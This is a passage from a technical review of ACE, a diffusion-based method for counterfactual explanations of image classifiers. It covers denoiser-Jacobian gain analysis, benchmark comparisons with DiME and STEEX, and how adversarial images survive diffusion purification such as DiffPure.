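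ACE's forward process shrinks the image as well as adding noise. Dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}$ turns it into the form above, with $\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha_\tau)/\bar\alpha_\tau$, as Zhang and colleagues note. If ACE's filter were one ideal denoising, the Jacobian from the attacked image $x'$ to the filtered image would therefore be

$$J = \frac{\bar\alpha_\tau}{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_\tau).$$

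For example, $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.9$ corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 0.111$.

### Gradients through other generative models

In *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, Chung, Sim and colleagues steer a diffusion model to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. They take the gradient of the measurement error through the denoised estimate rather than directly at the noisy image. According to *An Empirical Study of Sampling Hyperparameters in Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (2025), this works because the denoiser acts locally as a projection onto the image manifold. The denoiser's Jacobian spans the *tangent space*, the directions that run along the manifold, so it removes the part of the gradient that points off the manifold.

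*Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this, showing that $J$ approaches the exact projection onto the tangent space as the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero. The Gaussian formula gives the same limit, because the gain is zero where $\lambda$ is exactly zero and tends to 1 where $\lambda$ is positive.

The proof by Chung and colleagues assumes a locally flat manifold, as *Conditioning Generative Latent Optimization for Sparse-View CT Image Reconstruction* (2023) points out, but real images are less regular. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) attributes artefacts in reconstructed images to the guidance gradient and adds an explicit projection to remove them.

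The closest theoretical work on counterfactuals is by Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. They attack a classifier through a generative model $g$, which turns a latent vector $z$ into an image, and follow the gradient with respect to $z$. With $G = \partial g/\partial z$ and step size $\eta$, one step changes the image by approximately

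$$\Delta x = \eta\, G G^\top \nabla_x f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the target probability. ACE has the same structure. A plain gradient step moves $x'$ by $-\alpha J^\top\nabla L$, which moves the filtered image by $-\alpha JJ^\top\nabla L$. The gain thus enters twice, once when the gradient travels back and once when the change travels forward, and a direction with a gain of 0.01 moves the filtered image at one ten-thousandth of the original rate.

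Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained model, $GG^\top$ shrinks directions that lead off the data, and shrinks them to zero as the data's thickness in those directions goes to zero. They test this on data along a helix in three-dimensional space. Over 1,000 successful searches, following the ordinary gradient ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, while following the gradient through the generative model ended at 0.01. They also report that ordinary attacks on a hair-colour classifier for CelebA produced noise-like changes, while their own method produced visible ones.

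Later papers dispute the scope of this guarantee. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that standard generative models distort the shape of the data, so a search in their latent space can still leave the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) likewise argues that such searches can produce off-manifold adversarial examples.

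Even with better geometry, faint patterns could still affect the attack gradient. Photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, if only because of sensor noise and compression. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (2020) notes that the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser is positive definite, so no direction has a gain of exactly zero. A classifier that is sensitive enough to a faint pattern can therefore make up for the small gain in that direction.

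### A worked example with two directions

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose images vary in only two directions. The visible direction $x_1$ has variance 1 and could stand for the shape of the mouth. The invisible direction $x_2$ is a faint pattern with variance 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the gains are

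$$g_1 = \frac{1}{1.01} = 0.990, \qquad g_2 = \frac{0.0001}{0.0101} = 0.0099.$$

The classifier's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is $x_1 + w x_2$. The attack must raise it by 1 with the smallest change to the input in $\ell_2$ distance. The calculation ignores the random variation that the filter adds. If the logit has sensitivities $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the two inputs, the smallest change is $\delta = (a_1, a_2)/(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$.

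Let $w = 50$. An attack on the bare classifier has sensitivities 1 and 50, so it changes $x_1$ by 0.0004 and $x_2$ by 0.02. Practically the whole effect comes from the invisible pattern. Denoising the result once leaves a logit change of

$$0.990 \times 0.0004 + 50 \times 0.0099 \times 0.02 \approx 0.010,$$

or about 1% of the original effect.

When the attack goes through the filter, the logit's sensitivity is 0.990 to the mouth direction and $50 \times 0.0099 = 0.495$ to the invisible direction, so the attack mainly changes the mouth. It moves the input by 0.808 along the mouth direction and 0.404 along the invisible one, and the filter reduces these changes to 0.800 and 0.004. The visible change to the mouth therefore accounts for 80% of the rise in the logit that flips the classification, and the invisible change accounts for the other 20%.

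The change of 0.404 in the unfiltered input is forty times the normal spread of $x_2$. The attack has to make a much larger change to the input for a small, invisible shift to survive the filter. This may be one source of the unrealistic artefacts that Jeanneret and colleagues found in some pre-explanations and that disappeared after filtering. But the artefacts may still influence the classifier after they disappear. In the example, the remaining change of 0.004 is well within the normal spread of $x_2$, yet it produces a fifth of the attack's effect on the classifier.

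With $w = 500$, the sensitivities through the filter become 0.990 and 4.95, and the invisible direction supplies 96% of the rise. The filtered image differs from the original by only 0.038 in the visible direction and 0.002 in the invisible one, so the attack still produces what is essentially an adversarial example, even through the denoiser.

In general, the invisible direction's share is

$$\frac{(w g_2)^2}{g_1^2 + (w g_2)^2},$$

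which reaches one half at $w = g_1/g_2 = 100$. The crossover is the ratio of the two gains. The filter sets a price on invisible changes, and a classifier that responds strongly enough to them makes the price worth paying.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) gives a similar account of ordinary attacks. Unconstrained attacks almost always leave the manifold because flipping the class usually takes a smaller change off the manifold than on it. A filter that makes it harder to flip the class with off-manifold changes pushes the attack towards the manifold, but doesn't ensure that the changes it finds there are relevant to the class.

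### Faint changes with a high gain

The gain in a direction depends on how much images vary in that direction. When a change is spread over many pixels, this variation is a poor guide to how visible the change is.

Suppose the overall brightness of CelebA photographs varies, so that all 49,152 numbers in an image shift together with a standard deviation of 0.02. If pixel values run from -1 to 1, this is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels, which few people would notice. Along the corresponding direction in pixel space, the standard deviation is $0.02 \times \sqrt{49{,}152} \approx 4.4$ and the variance is about 20. With $\sigma^2 = 0.111$, the Gaussian formula gives a gain of 0.994, so the filter barely weakens the change. It would also barely weaken a slight colour cast or a scanner's texture, if the training images vary in this way.

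The toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues is an even clearer case, because an attack on it shifts all the weak features together. Within each class, the data have a spread of 1 along this combined direction, and the two classes also differ along it. An ideal denoiser for these data would therefore let through at least $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the attack, which is 0.9 at $\sigma^2 = 0.111$.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. Bender and colleagues expect backpropagation through the denoising steps to suppress the part of the classifier's gradient that doesn't align with the manifold. But classifiers also respond erratically to small changes along the manifold, and they argue that neither ACE nor DiME can deal with this. The covariance formula supports their argument. It doesn't depend on the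 classifier or on what a change means, so an ideal denoiser treats a smile and a watermark alike if both vary equally in the candidate images.

### Raising the noise level

A higher $\tau$ increases $\sigma^2$, which lowers all the gains, especially those of faint patterns. The table applies the Gaussian formula to the example's two directions and to a third with variance 0.01, which could represent a small but visible detail such as a wrinkle.

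| $\bar\alpha_\tau$ | $\sigma^2$ | Gain, variance 1 | Gain, variance 0.01 | Gain, variance 0.0001 | Crossover $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.900 | 0.111 | 0.900 | 0.083 | 0.0009 | 1,001 |
| 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

Lowering $\bar\alpha_\tau$ from 0.990 to 0.900 makes the invisible direction ten times harder for the attack to use, relative to the visible one. Adding more noise after that helps less and less, because the crossover can't exceed 10,000, the ratio of the two data variances. No noise level blocks the invisible direction completely, and a faint pattern with a large variance, such as the brightness shift above, stays easy to use at every noise level.

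The same increase in noise reduces the wrinkle's gain from 0.50 to 0.083, so the attack becomes less likely to use the wrinkle even if the classifier relies on it. Jeanneret and colleagues keep the noise low so that the filter alone doesn't change the class, but this makes their explanations less varied. When they generated several explanations for the same image without the repainting stage, the average perceptual distance between them was 0.110, compared with 0.213 for DiME, which goes much further into the chain.

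A common noise schedule, in which $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 levels, gives a rough idea of where ACE's settings lie. On that schedule, 5% of the chain corresponds to an $\bar\alpha_\tau$ of about 0.97, 10% to 0.90 and 20% to 0.66. The filter for street scenes would then let faint patterns through much more easily than the one for CelebA HQ faces.

More noise has another advantage, which the Gaussian formula hides. The covariance in the Jacobian covers only the images that could have produced this particular noisy picture, and at low noise these may all agree even about a feature that varies greatly across the dataset. Consider glasses, coded as $+1$ if a face has them and $-1$ if it doesn't, with both equally common. The ideal denoiser for this feature is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, and its gain is

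$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\cosh^2(y/\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a noisy value of exactly 1, the gain is only 0.005. The glasses are still clearly visible in the picture, so the denoiser restores them after any slight attempt to remove them. This highly visible feature's advantage over the example's invisible direction is only about 13 to 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the gain is 0.42 and the advantage is about 4,200 to 1.

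Halfway between the two values, at $y = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the gain is 4, so the filter amplifies the change. A slight push there determines whether the face gets glasses. An attack on such a feature would make little progress at first and then succeed suddenly. ACE adds fresh noise in every round, which helps because some draws bring the noisy value closer to the middle, where the gradient is stronger.

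### Learned, repeated and random denoising

Unlike the ideal denoiser, ACE's filter is a trained network that works in several steps and adds randomness at each one.

The covariance formula holds exactly only for the ideal denoiser. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, point out that a trained denoiser's Jacobian is not perfectly symmetric. The backward pass can therefore shrink a direction by a different amount than the forward pass does, which makes the gradient a somewhat inaccurate guide to what will survive filtering.

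Graikos and colleagues also estimated the ten largest gains of three diffusion-type models trained on ImageNet, using 100 images at each noise level. The models that generate better images had larger gains, although the average denoising errors of all three were nearly the same. We therefore can't predict how a diffusion model will affect attack gradients from its denoising error. The comparison is limited evidence about ACE, because the differences were most marked at higher noise levels than ACE uses and the models work on compressed images. The ten largest gains also describe only the changes that pass most easily, whereas how hard an invisible change is to make depends on the small gains, which Graikos and colleagues did not measure.

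Extra training to suppress responses to random perturbations improved the generated images, which suggests that ordinary denoisers shrink some irrelevant changes less than an ideal one would. An attacked input can also be unlike anything in the denoiser's training data. In the example with $w = 50$, the attack shifts $x_2$ by about four times the usual spread of noisy inputs in that direction, and training on ordinary noisy photographs does little to control the network's output there.

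Kharitenko and colleagues raise a related concern about guided sampling. A pretrained diffusion model doesn't confine its output to a thin manifold, because its random generation process gives some probability to practically every arrangement of pixels. A strong enough objective can therefore outweigh the model's bias toward realistic images. Their argument is about methods that steer the sampling, such as DiME, but ACE's filter has the same imperfection.

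Taking several steps matters less than one might expect, as long as the steps are random. For Gaussian data, an ideal random step from noise level $\sigma_t$ down to $\sigma_{t-1}$ multiplies a change by

$$\frac{\lambda + \sigma_{t-1}^2}{\lambda + \sigma_t^2}.$$

Over the whole chain, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma_\tau^2)$. This is the gain of a single ideal denoising, however many steps the chain has.

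Diffusion models can also denoise without randomness. Zhang and colleagues analyse such a deterministic update, which moves the image part of the way towards its denoised estimate at each step. Its factor for Gaussian data is $(\lambda+\sigma_{t-1}\sigma_t)/(\lambda+\sigma_t^2)$, and over many small steps the product approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma_\tau^2}}.$$

In the two-direction example, making the chain deterministic raises the invisible gain from 0.0099 to 0.0995 and lowers the crossover from $w = 100$ to $w = 10$. At $w = 50$, the invisible direction would supply 96% of the logit change instead of 20%. This happens because a deterministic chain can only turn the wide spread of noisy images into the narrower spread of clean ones by scaling, whereas a random chain discards more of its input and draws new detail in its place. ACE's random steps are therefore an advantage,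 at least in this idealised setting.

Backpropagating through the denoiser matters just as much. DiME's shortcut skips the denoiser's Jacobian in the backward pass, which in effect sets every gain to 1. The invisible part of the gradient then reaches the input at full strength, and the filter shrinks the change only in the forward pass. This too lowers the crossover to $w = 10$ for an attack like ACE. Zhang and colleagues also avoid differentiating the denoiser by taking a gradient step and then denoising. They prove that the result approaches the best point on the data. That guarantee keeps the image realistic, but it doesn't prevent the optimiser from exploiting a faint pattern that realistic images contain.

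An experiment by Jeanneret and colleagues shows that the number of steps matters in a real filter, unlike in the Gaussian calculation. They filtered pre-explanations of CelebA faces again, without repainting. For the smile attribute, 99.97% of the images were in the target class after the same shortened chain that the attack had used, but only 93.37% were after the full chain. For age, the figures were 99.77% and 93.50%. Jeanneret and colleagues expected the drop, since the attack had optimised the images for the shortened chain. At least 6% of the flips therefore depended on the version of the filter, though some of those images may simply have been close to the decision boundary.

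The random detail that the filter draws also affects the classifier. In the example, the filtered value of $x_2$ varies by about 0.01 from run to run, more than twice the attack's shift of 0.004. With $w = 50$, this variation moves the logit by about 0.5 in either direction. To succeed on most draws, an attack must therefore raise the average logit by more than 1. In this linear example, it would scale up both changes by the same factor, so the visible change becomes easier to see and the invisible one keeps its 20% share.

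ACE loses part of the protection that the Jacobian provides because PGD keeps only the gradient's sign. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two pixels, PGD would move both by the same amount, and at $w = 50$ the invisible share would rise from 20% to 33%. In a real photograph, a smile affects only some of the pixels. Elsewhere the filter may have reduced the gradient to almost nothing, but PGD still takes a full step. ACE depends on the distance penalty to pull such pixels back, and the filter shrinks the remaining faint changes again on the forward pass.

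## Benchmark results and the classifier weaknesses it exposed

In 2023, Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on celebrity faces, street scenes and three pairs of animals. They used existing classifiers so that ACE and its competitors would explain the same networks. DenseNet121 networks classified the faces and street scenes, and a ResNet50 classified the ImageNet animals. The main competitors were DiME and STEEX, a method that Jacob and colleagues published in 2022.

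### Flip rates

Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE flips the classifier on more than 99% of the CelebA and street-scene images, but their ImageNet rates are often well below the 95% they state as ACE's minimum. With $\ell_1$ as the distance, ACE flipped the classifier on 47% of the zebra and sorrel horse images, 77% of the cheetah and cougar images, and 85% of the Egyptian and Persian cat images. With $\ell_2$, the rates were 81%, 95% and 97%.

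They attribute this to the complexity of ImageNet, where the classifier uses many factors, including the background. That seems reasonable, since the target class must also outscore 999 others. The higher rates with $\ell_2$ are not necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra flips may come from the widespread faint changes that this penalty allows.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, reran ACE and got much lower success rates on CelebA HQ, 77.5% for smiling and 63.45% for age. On the animal pairs, the rates were between 76.67% and 80%. They were comparing ACE with their own method, and different settings may explain part of the gap. The animal results are also rough, because the percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth and may come from as few as 30 images per pair. Still, ACE's success on CelebA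 HQ seems to depend on the settings more than was apparent from the original figure.

### Comparison with DiME and STEEX

The table compares ACE with DiME on five scores:

- FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, here between the originals and the counterfactuals. Lower is better.
- sFID is a version of FID that never compares a counterfactual with its own original. Jeanneret and colleagues split the photographs in two, compare the counterfactuals of one half with the originals of the other, and average ten such splits.
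- MNAC is the average number of face attributes, such as lipstick or a beard, that change according to a separate network called the oracle. Lower is supposed to be better.
- CD, or correlation difference, measures whether attributes change together as often as they occur together in the dataset. Lower is better.
- COUT runs from -1 to 1. It measures how quickly the classifier moves to the target class as pixels from the counterfactual replace those of the original, starting with the most altered. According to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a high value means that sparse changes flip the decision.

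| Task | Method | FID | sFID | MNAC | CD | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 | 2.30 | 0.526 |
| | ACE $\ell_1$ | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.783 |
| | ACE $\ell_2$ | 1.90 | 4.56 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 0.624 |
| CelebA, age | DiME | 4.15 | 5.89 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 0.444 |
| | ACE $\ell_1$ | 1.45 | 4.12 | 3.20 | 2.94 | 0.718 |
| | ACE $\ell_2$ | 2.08 | 4.62 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 0.564 |
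| CelebA HQ, smile | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 0.650 |
| | ACE $\ell_1$ | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 0.550 |
| | ACE $\ell_2$ | 6.93 | 22.0 | 1.87 | 2.21 | 0.595 |
| CelebA HQ, age | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 | 2.10 | 4.29 | 0.562 |
| | ACE $\ell_1$ | 5.31 | 21.7 | 1.53 | 5.40 | 0.398 |
| | ACE $\ell_2$ | 16.4 | 28.2 | 1.92 | 4.21 | 0.530 |
| BDD100k | DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | – | – | 0.244 |
| | ACE $\ell_1$ | 1.02 | 6.25 | – | – | 0.745 |
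| | ACE $\ell_2$ | 1.56 | 6.53 | – | – | 0.788 |

ACE wins most of these comparisons. STEEX is further behind, with an FID of 10.2 for smiles on CelebA, 21.9 for smiles on CelebA HQ and 58.8 on BDD100k. ACE beats DiME on almost every CelebA metric with either distance. Jeanneret and colleagues write that it does so on every one, but the $\ell_1$ version changes slightly more attributes than DiME for age, 3.20 against 3.13.

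On CelebA HQ, DiME has a better COUT than ACE for both smile and age, and a better CD for smile. Its CD for age lies between those of the two ACE versions. DiME's explanations are also more varied, with a diversity score of 0.213 compared with 0.110 for ACE. Varying the step sizes in the repainting stage raised ACE's score to 0.1436. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that some of DiME's variety comes from parts of the picture that should stay the same, such as the background.

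The comparison on CelebA HQ and BDD100k may be a little unfair to DiME, whose designers had tuned it only for CelebA. With its default settings, it flipped the classifier's decision on 41% of the CelebA HQ images. Jeanneret and colleagues raised this to 97% by increasing the weight of its loss, which may have made its images less realistic. On BDD100k they shortened the part of the chain that DiME uses, but couldn't get its flip rate above 90.5%.

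FID and MNAC cover only the images whose classification flipped, so a method can fail on the hard cases without hurting these scores. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this problem in their earlier work on DiME, when they reran a competing method, DiVE, and it flipped only 44.6% of the faces for the smile attribute.

A low MNAC can mislead too, as they point out. Many CelebA attributes go together with smiling. If a classifier has learned to use several of them, a method that reveals them all will change more attributes than one that edits only the mouth, and will get a worse MNAC. They introduced CD for this reason:

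$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a |c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}|.$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to them. CD compares these changes with the labels rather than with the classifier's behavior. If a classifier ignores lipstick even though lipstick and smiling are correlated in the labels, a method that correctly adds no lipstick gets a worse CD.

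### How the filter and the repainting stage affect the scores

When Jeanneret and colleagues filtered the CelebA pre-explanations again, they also scored each version of the image. Each cell gives the value for smiling and then for age.

| Image | FID | sFID | MNAC | CD | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 1.87 / 3.93 | 4.63 / 6.71 | 3.48 / 3.76 | 3.05 / 3.17 | 99.82 / 99.55 |
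| Filtered, shortened chain | 8.31 / 7.10 | 10.30 / 9.09 | 3.43 / 3.13 | 1.68 / 2.66 | 99.97 / 99.77 |
| Filtered, full chain | 2.64 / 4.23 | 4.61 / 6.20 | 3.16 / 3.53 | 1.56 / 3.04 | 93.37 / 93.50 |
| Finished ACE image | 1.27 / 2.08 | 3.97 / 4.62 | 2.94 / 2.94 | 1.73 / 2.82 | 99.86 / 99.35 |

Jeanneret and colleagues expected the full chain's lower flip rate and treated it as a practical matter. When they varied the repainting steps to get more diverse explanations, they used only settings that preserved the flip rate.

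The image scores make the drop more worrying. The full chain is the better denoiser, with an FID of 2.64 for smiles against 8.31 for the shortened chain. The lost flips therefore disappear under a more careful version of the same filter, as expected if some of them exploited the shortened chain's errors. Both chains use the same trained network. A diffusion model with different weights could undo more flips, but this experiment doesn't measure how many. Still, more than 93% of the flips survive, so most of them don't depend on the exact step sizes. Measuring how often the full chain changes the class of unattacked photographs would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

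Jeanneret and colleagues conclude from the CD scores that the diffusion model captures how attributes depend on one another. For smiles, filtering with the shortened chain barely changes the number of altered attributes (3.48 before, 3.43 after) but improves CD from 3.05 to 1.68. The age results support this conclusion less well, since CD improves only from 3.17 to 2.66, or to 3.04 with the full chain.

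### Weaknesses found by looking at the images

Jeanneret and colleagues looked for recurring changes in ACE's counterfactual images to find out what the CelebA HQ classifier had learned, since the benchmark scores show little about this. Many of the faces that went from young to old had acquired a frown. Faces that went from not smiling to smiling often had higher cheekbones and redder cheeks.

They then tested both patterns by taking photographs. One person posed with and without a frown in the same setting, and the frown changed the classifier's prediction from young to old. They also photographed a person with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier labelled the photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence in that label. High cheekbones are plausibly a shortcut, because a smile lifts the cheeks and the two will often occur together in the training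 photographs.

These photographs are good evidence that the classifier responds to something visible about the face, at least in the frowning picture, because the diffusion model did not produce the frown. ACE's images also gave the researchers the idea for the photographs, which images with invisible noise could not have done.

But a handful of photographs can't show how often the cue works. If a frown works in one trial out of one, we can rule out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes with ten randomly chosen people would raise that limit to 74%. A frown also wrinkles the forehead and narrows the eyes, and a fair test would compare it with expressions that the counterfactual images did not suggest. The cheekbone photograph is weaker evidence still, because we can't tell from a single mistaken "smiling" label which feature of the face caused it. The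 make-up test is better, since the person stayed the same and the colour of the cheeks changed.

The photographs also don't show what changed the classifier's decision on the counterfactual images. An edited image can contain both a frown and a faint pattern, so the pattern may have been the main cause even if a frown alone is enough in one photograph.

In street scenes, ACE changed the classifier's decision between driving forward and slowing down by adding traffic-light colours to buildings. This suggests that the classifier responds to coloured spots even where there is no traffic light, which would be a serious fault in a car. Jeanneret and colleagues had to enlarge parts of the pictures to make these changes easy to see, and they did not test the idea on real streets.

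ACE's ImageNet edits look more familiar, such as adding stripes to horses, spots to cougars and fluffy fur to Egyptian cats. When it turned zebras into sorrel horses, it sometimes added a stable-like background as well as brown fur, which is consistent with the classifier using the setting.

It isn't always clear whether such an edit reveals a fault in the classifier or is just an error by the editing method. Qiao and colleagues criticise ACE for putting dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older. They trace the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. But if the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, the patch correctly shows a fault in the classifier, and removing the patch would hide that fault. Qiao and colleagues' own method penalises changes to features that they identify as merely correlated with the class. Raising the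 penalty lowered the flip rate, which they take as a sign that many flips had relied on shortcuts.

### Why the scores can't detect an adversarial image

If the filter fails and ACE returns an imperceptible adversarial image, the image would still do very well on most of the scores above, but it would be useless for finding faults. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that people can't analyse noise for spurious correlations if they can't perceive it.

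Its flip rate would be perfect, since changing the decision is all that an attack has to do. Its closeness to the original would be nearly perfect for the same reason that people can't see the change. FID would be close to zero, as its formula shows:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_F-\mu_{CF}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_F+\Sigma_{CF}-2\sqrt{\Sigma_F\Sigma_{CF}}\big).$$

The means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ describe the features that an image-recognition network computes from the originals ($F$) and the counterfactuals ($CF$). If the two sets are the same, both terms are zero. A method can therefore get an excellent FID by barely changing the images, provided the changes don't also alter the network's features much.

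Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this bias and used sFID to reduce it. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also warns that subtle edits distort FID. sFID cuts ACE's lead over DiME roughly in half, from 1.90 points to 0.92 for smiles on CelebA and from 14.9 to 7.5 on CelebA HQ. But it doesn't solve the problem discussed here. When photographs are altered imperceptibly, sFID compares one half of the real dataset with the other half, and edited images are unlikely to beat that score.

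The intermediate images show this effect, since pre-explanations can score better than the finished images even when they still need cleaning. Some contain the unrealistic artefacts mentioned earlier, which filtering removes. Yet for smiles, the pre-explanations have a better FID than either filtered version, and their sFID of 4.63 practically equals the full chain's 4.61. They also score higher on a face-recognition network's measure of how alike two faces are. On CelebA HQ, the pre-explanations for smiles scored 0.920, the finished ACE images 0.894 and DiME's images 0.673.

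MNAC gives a perfect score of zero to an adversarial image that fools only the classifier under study, because the oracle detects no changed attributes. A counterfactual that really adds a smile should score worse, since the oracle should detect at least that one change. CD partly avoids this problem, because an image that changes no attributes can't reproduce the correlations in the data. The adversarial image could score well or badly on COUT, depending on how concentrated the noise is.

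Experiments with other methods mostly support this argument. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows a handwritten 7 with two counterfactuals for the class 9. The one that still looks like a 7 has a distance score ten times better than the one that looks like a 9. Across the digits as a whole, the paper's version of FID was also better for a plain gradient search (50.23) than for a generative method that drew recognisable digits (90.73).

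On CelebA-HQ faces, however, the FID computed by Hvilshøj and colleagues ranked the methods correctly, with 98.35 for the generative method and 205.59 for the gradient search. FID can therefore detect some small changes. But they computed it with a network identical to the one their gradient search attacked, and such a network may be more sensitive to the attack than the usual Inception network. They recommend adding a second classifier as a check, and the non-adversarial rate uses the same idea.

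ACE's own results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of its best scores come from the street scenes, where it flips the classifier's decision on at least 99.9% of the images and the edited images score at least 0.994 for similarity to the originals, against a maximum of 1. The filter for these scenes covers only 5% of the diffusion chain, the smallest share for any dataset. A nearly perfect method would produce such scores, because a traffic light takes up little of the picture, but so would an adversarial attack that passed through a weak filter.

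*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which presents a newer method, reports neither FID nor any measure of closeness, on the grounds that many small changes scattered over an image score well but give the user no information. It also shows results for sixteen randomly chosen faces and a blond-hair classifier. ACE flipped the classifier's prediction for most of these faces through faint, low-contrast changes, the kind that the older scores favour.

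### A valid flip may still misdescribe the classifier

Even a visible, realistic change to an image can misrepresent what a classifier has learned. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. Another returned something like an adversarial example, and a third, which searches through a generative model, produced a plausible 7. The network classified all three images as 7s with high confidence.

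All three are valid counterfactuals, so we can't use validity to decide which one best describes the network. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual *faithful* if it fits what the classifier has learned about the target class. To estimate faithfulness, they generate images from the classifier alone, starting from random pixels and following its gradient towards the class with some added noise. They then measure the counterfactual's distance from these images. By this measure, a strange-looking image can be more faithful than a beautiful one if the classifier has learned something strange.

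They object to the third method because its explanation depends on the generative model as well as the classifier, and the generative model can make the result look sensible even when the classifier isn't. The objection also applies to ACE. A diffusion model trained on faces has learned what smiles look like, so once the attack has pushed a mouth far enough in that direction, the denoiser can complete the smile. A viewer who sees teeth in the finished image can't tell whether the classifier relies on teeth or the diffusion model added them because smiling people usually show them.

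## Adversarial images that survive denoising

Computer-security researchers have tested the denoising filter harder than explanation researchers have, because some use it to defend classifiers and others try to break that defence. An attack on a classifier defended this way has nearly the same objective as ACE's first stage. If such attacks fool the classifier with changes that people don't notice, ACE's search could return such changes too.

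### Attacks made without the filter

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested its method, DiffPure, against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Without purification, the classifier got every attacked image wrong. Purifying the images first removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The classifier then got 89.58% of the attacked images right, about the same as the 89.02% it achieved on purified images that had not been attacked. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 67.01% and 67.79%.

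This result says little about ACE, because the attack knew nothing of the filter. Nie and colleagues also offer two theorems in support of purification, but neither fills the gap. The first proves that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones, without showing how close they are at any particular noise level. The second limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can lie from the clean original $x$:

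$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s .$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the adversarial perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with the noise level, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. Nie and colleagues use this bound to explain why too much noise damages the picture. But the bound includes the full size of the perturbation at every noise level, so the theorem doesn't show that purification removes any of it.

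The noise levels of the two methods overlap. The last column uses the same common noise schedule as the earlier estimates for ACE.

| Filter | Images | Share of the chain | Approximate $\bar\alpha_\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Street scenes | 5% | 0.97 |
| ACE | CelebA | 10% | 0.90 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 15% | 0.79 |
| ACE | CelebA HQ, ImageNet | 20% | 0.66 |
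| DiffPure | CelebA HQ | 40–50% | 0.20–0.08 |

On ImageNet, ACE goes slightly further into the chain than DiffPure, but on CelebA HQ it goes at most half as far. Noising an image through the same share of the chain also gives less protection when the image is larger. The total strength of a faint pattern grows with the square root of the number of pixel values it covers, while the noise along any one direction stays the same. A CelebA image has 16 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an equally faint pattern is four times as strong relative to the noise.

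### Attacks computed through the filter

Nie and colleagues also let the attack use gradients taken through the filter, as ACE does. The purified classifier's accuracy fell to 70.64% on CIFAR-10 and, with a limit of 4/255, to 40.93% on ImageNet. To save memory, they computed these gradients with the *adjoint method*, which solves a second equation along the chain instead of storing every intermediate result.

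Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that this method gave attackers poor gradients because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced the long denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and backpropagated directly through it. ACE's re-spacing is the same technique. The table compares attacks on DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first three figures come from Nie and colleagues and the last three from Lee and Kim.

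| Source of the gradient | Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier | AutoAttack | 89.58 |
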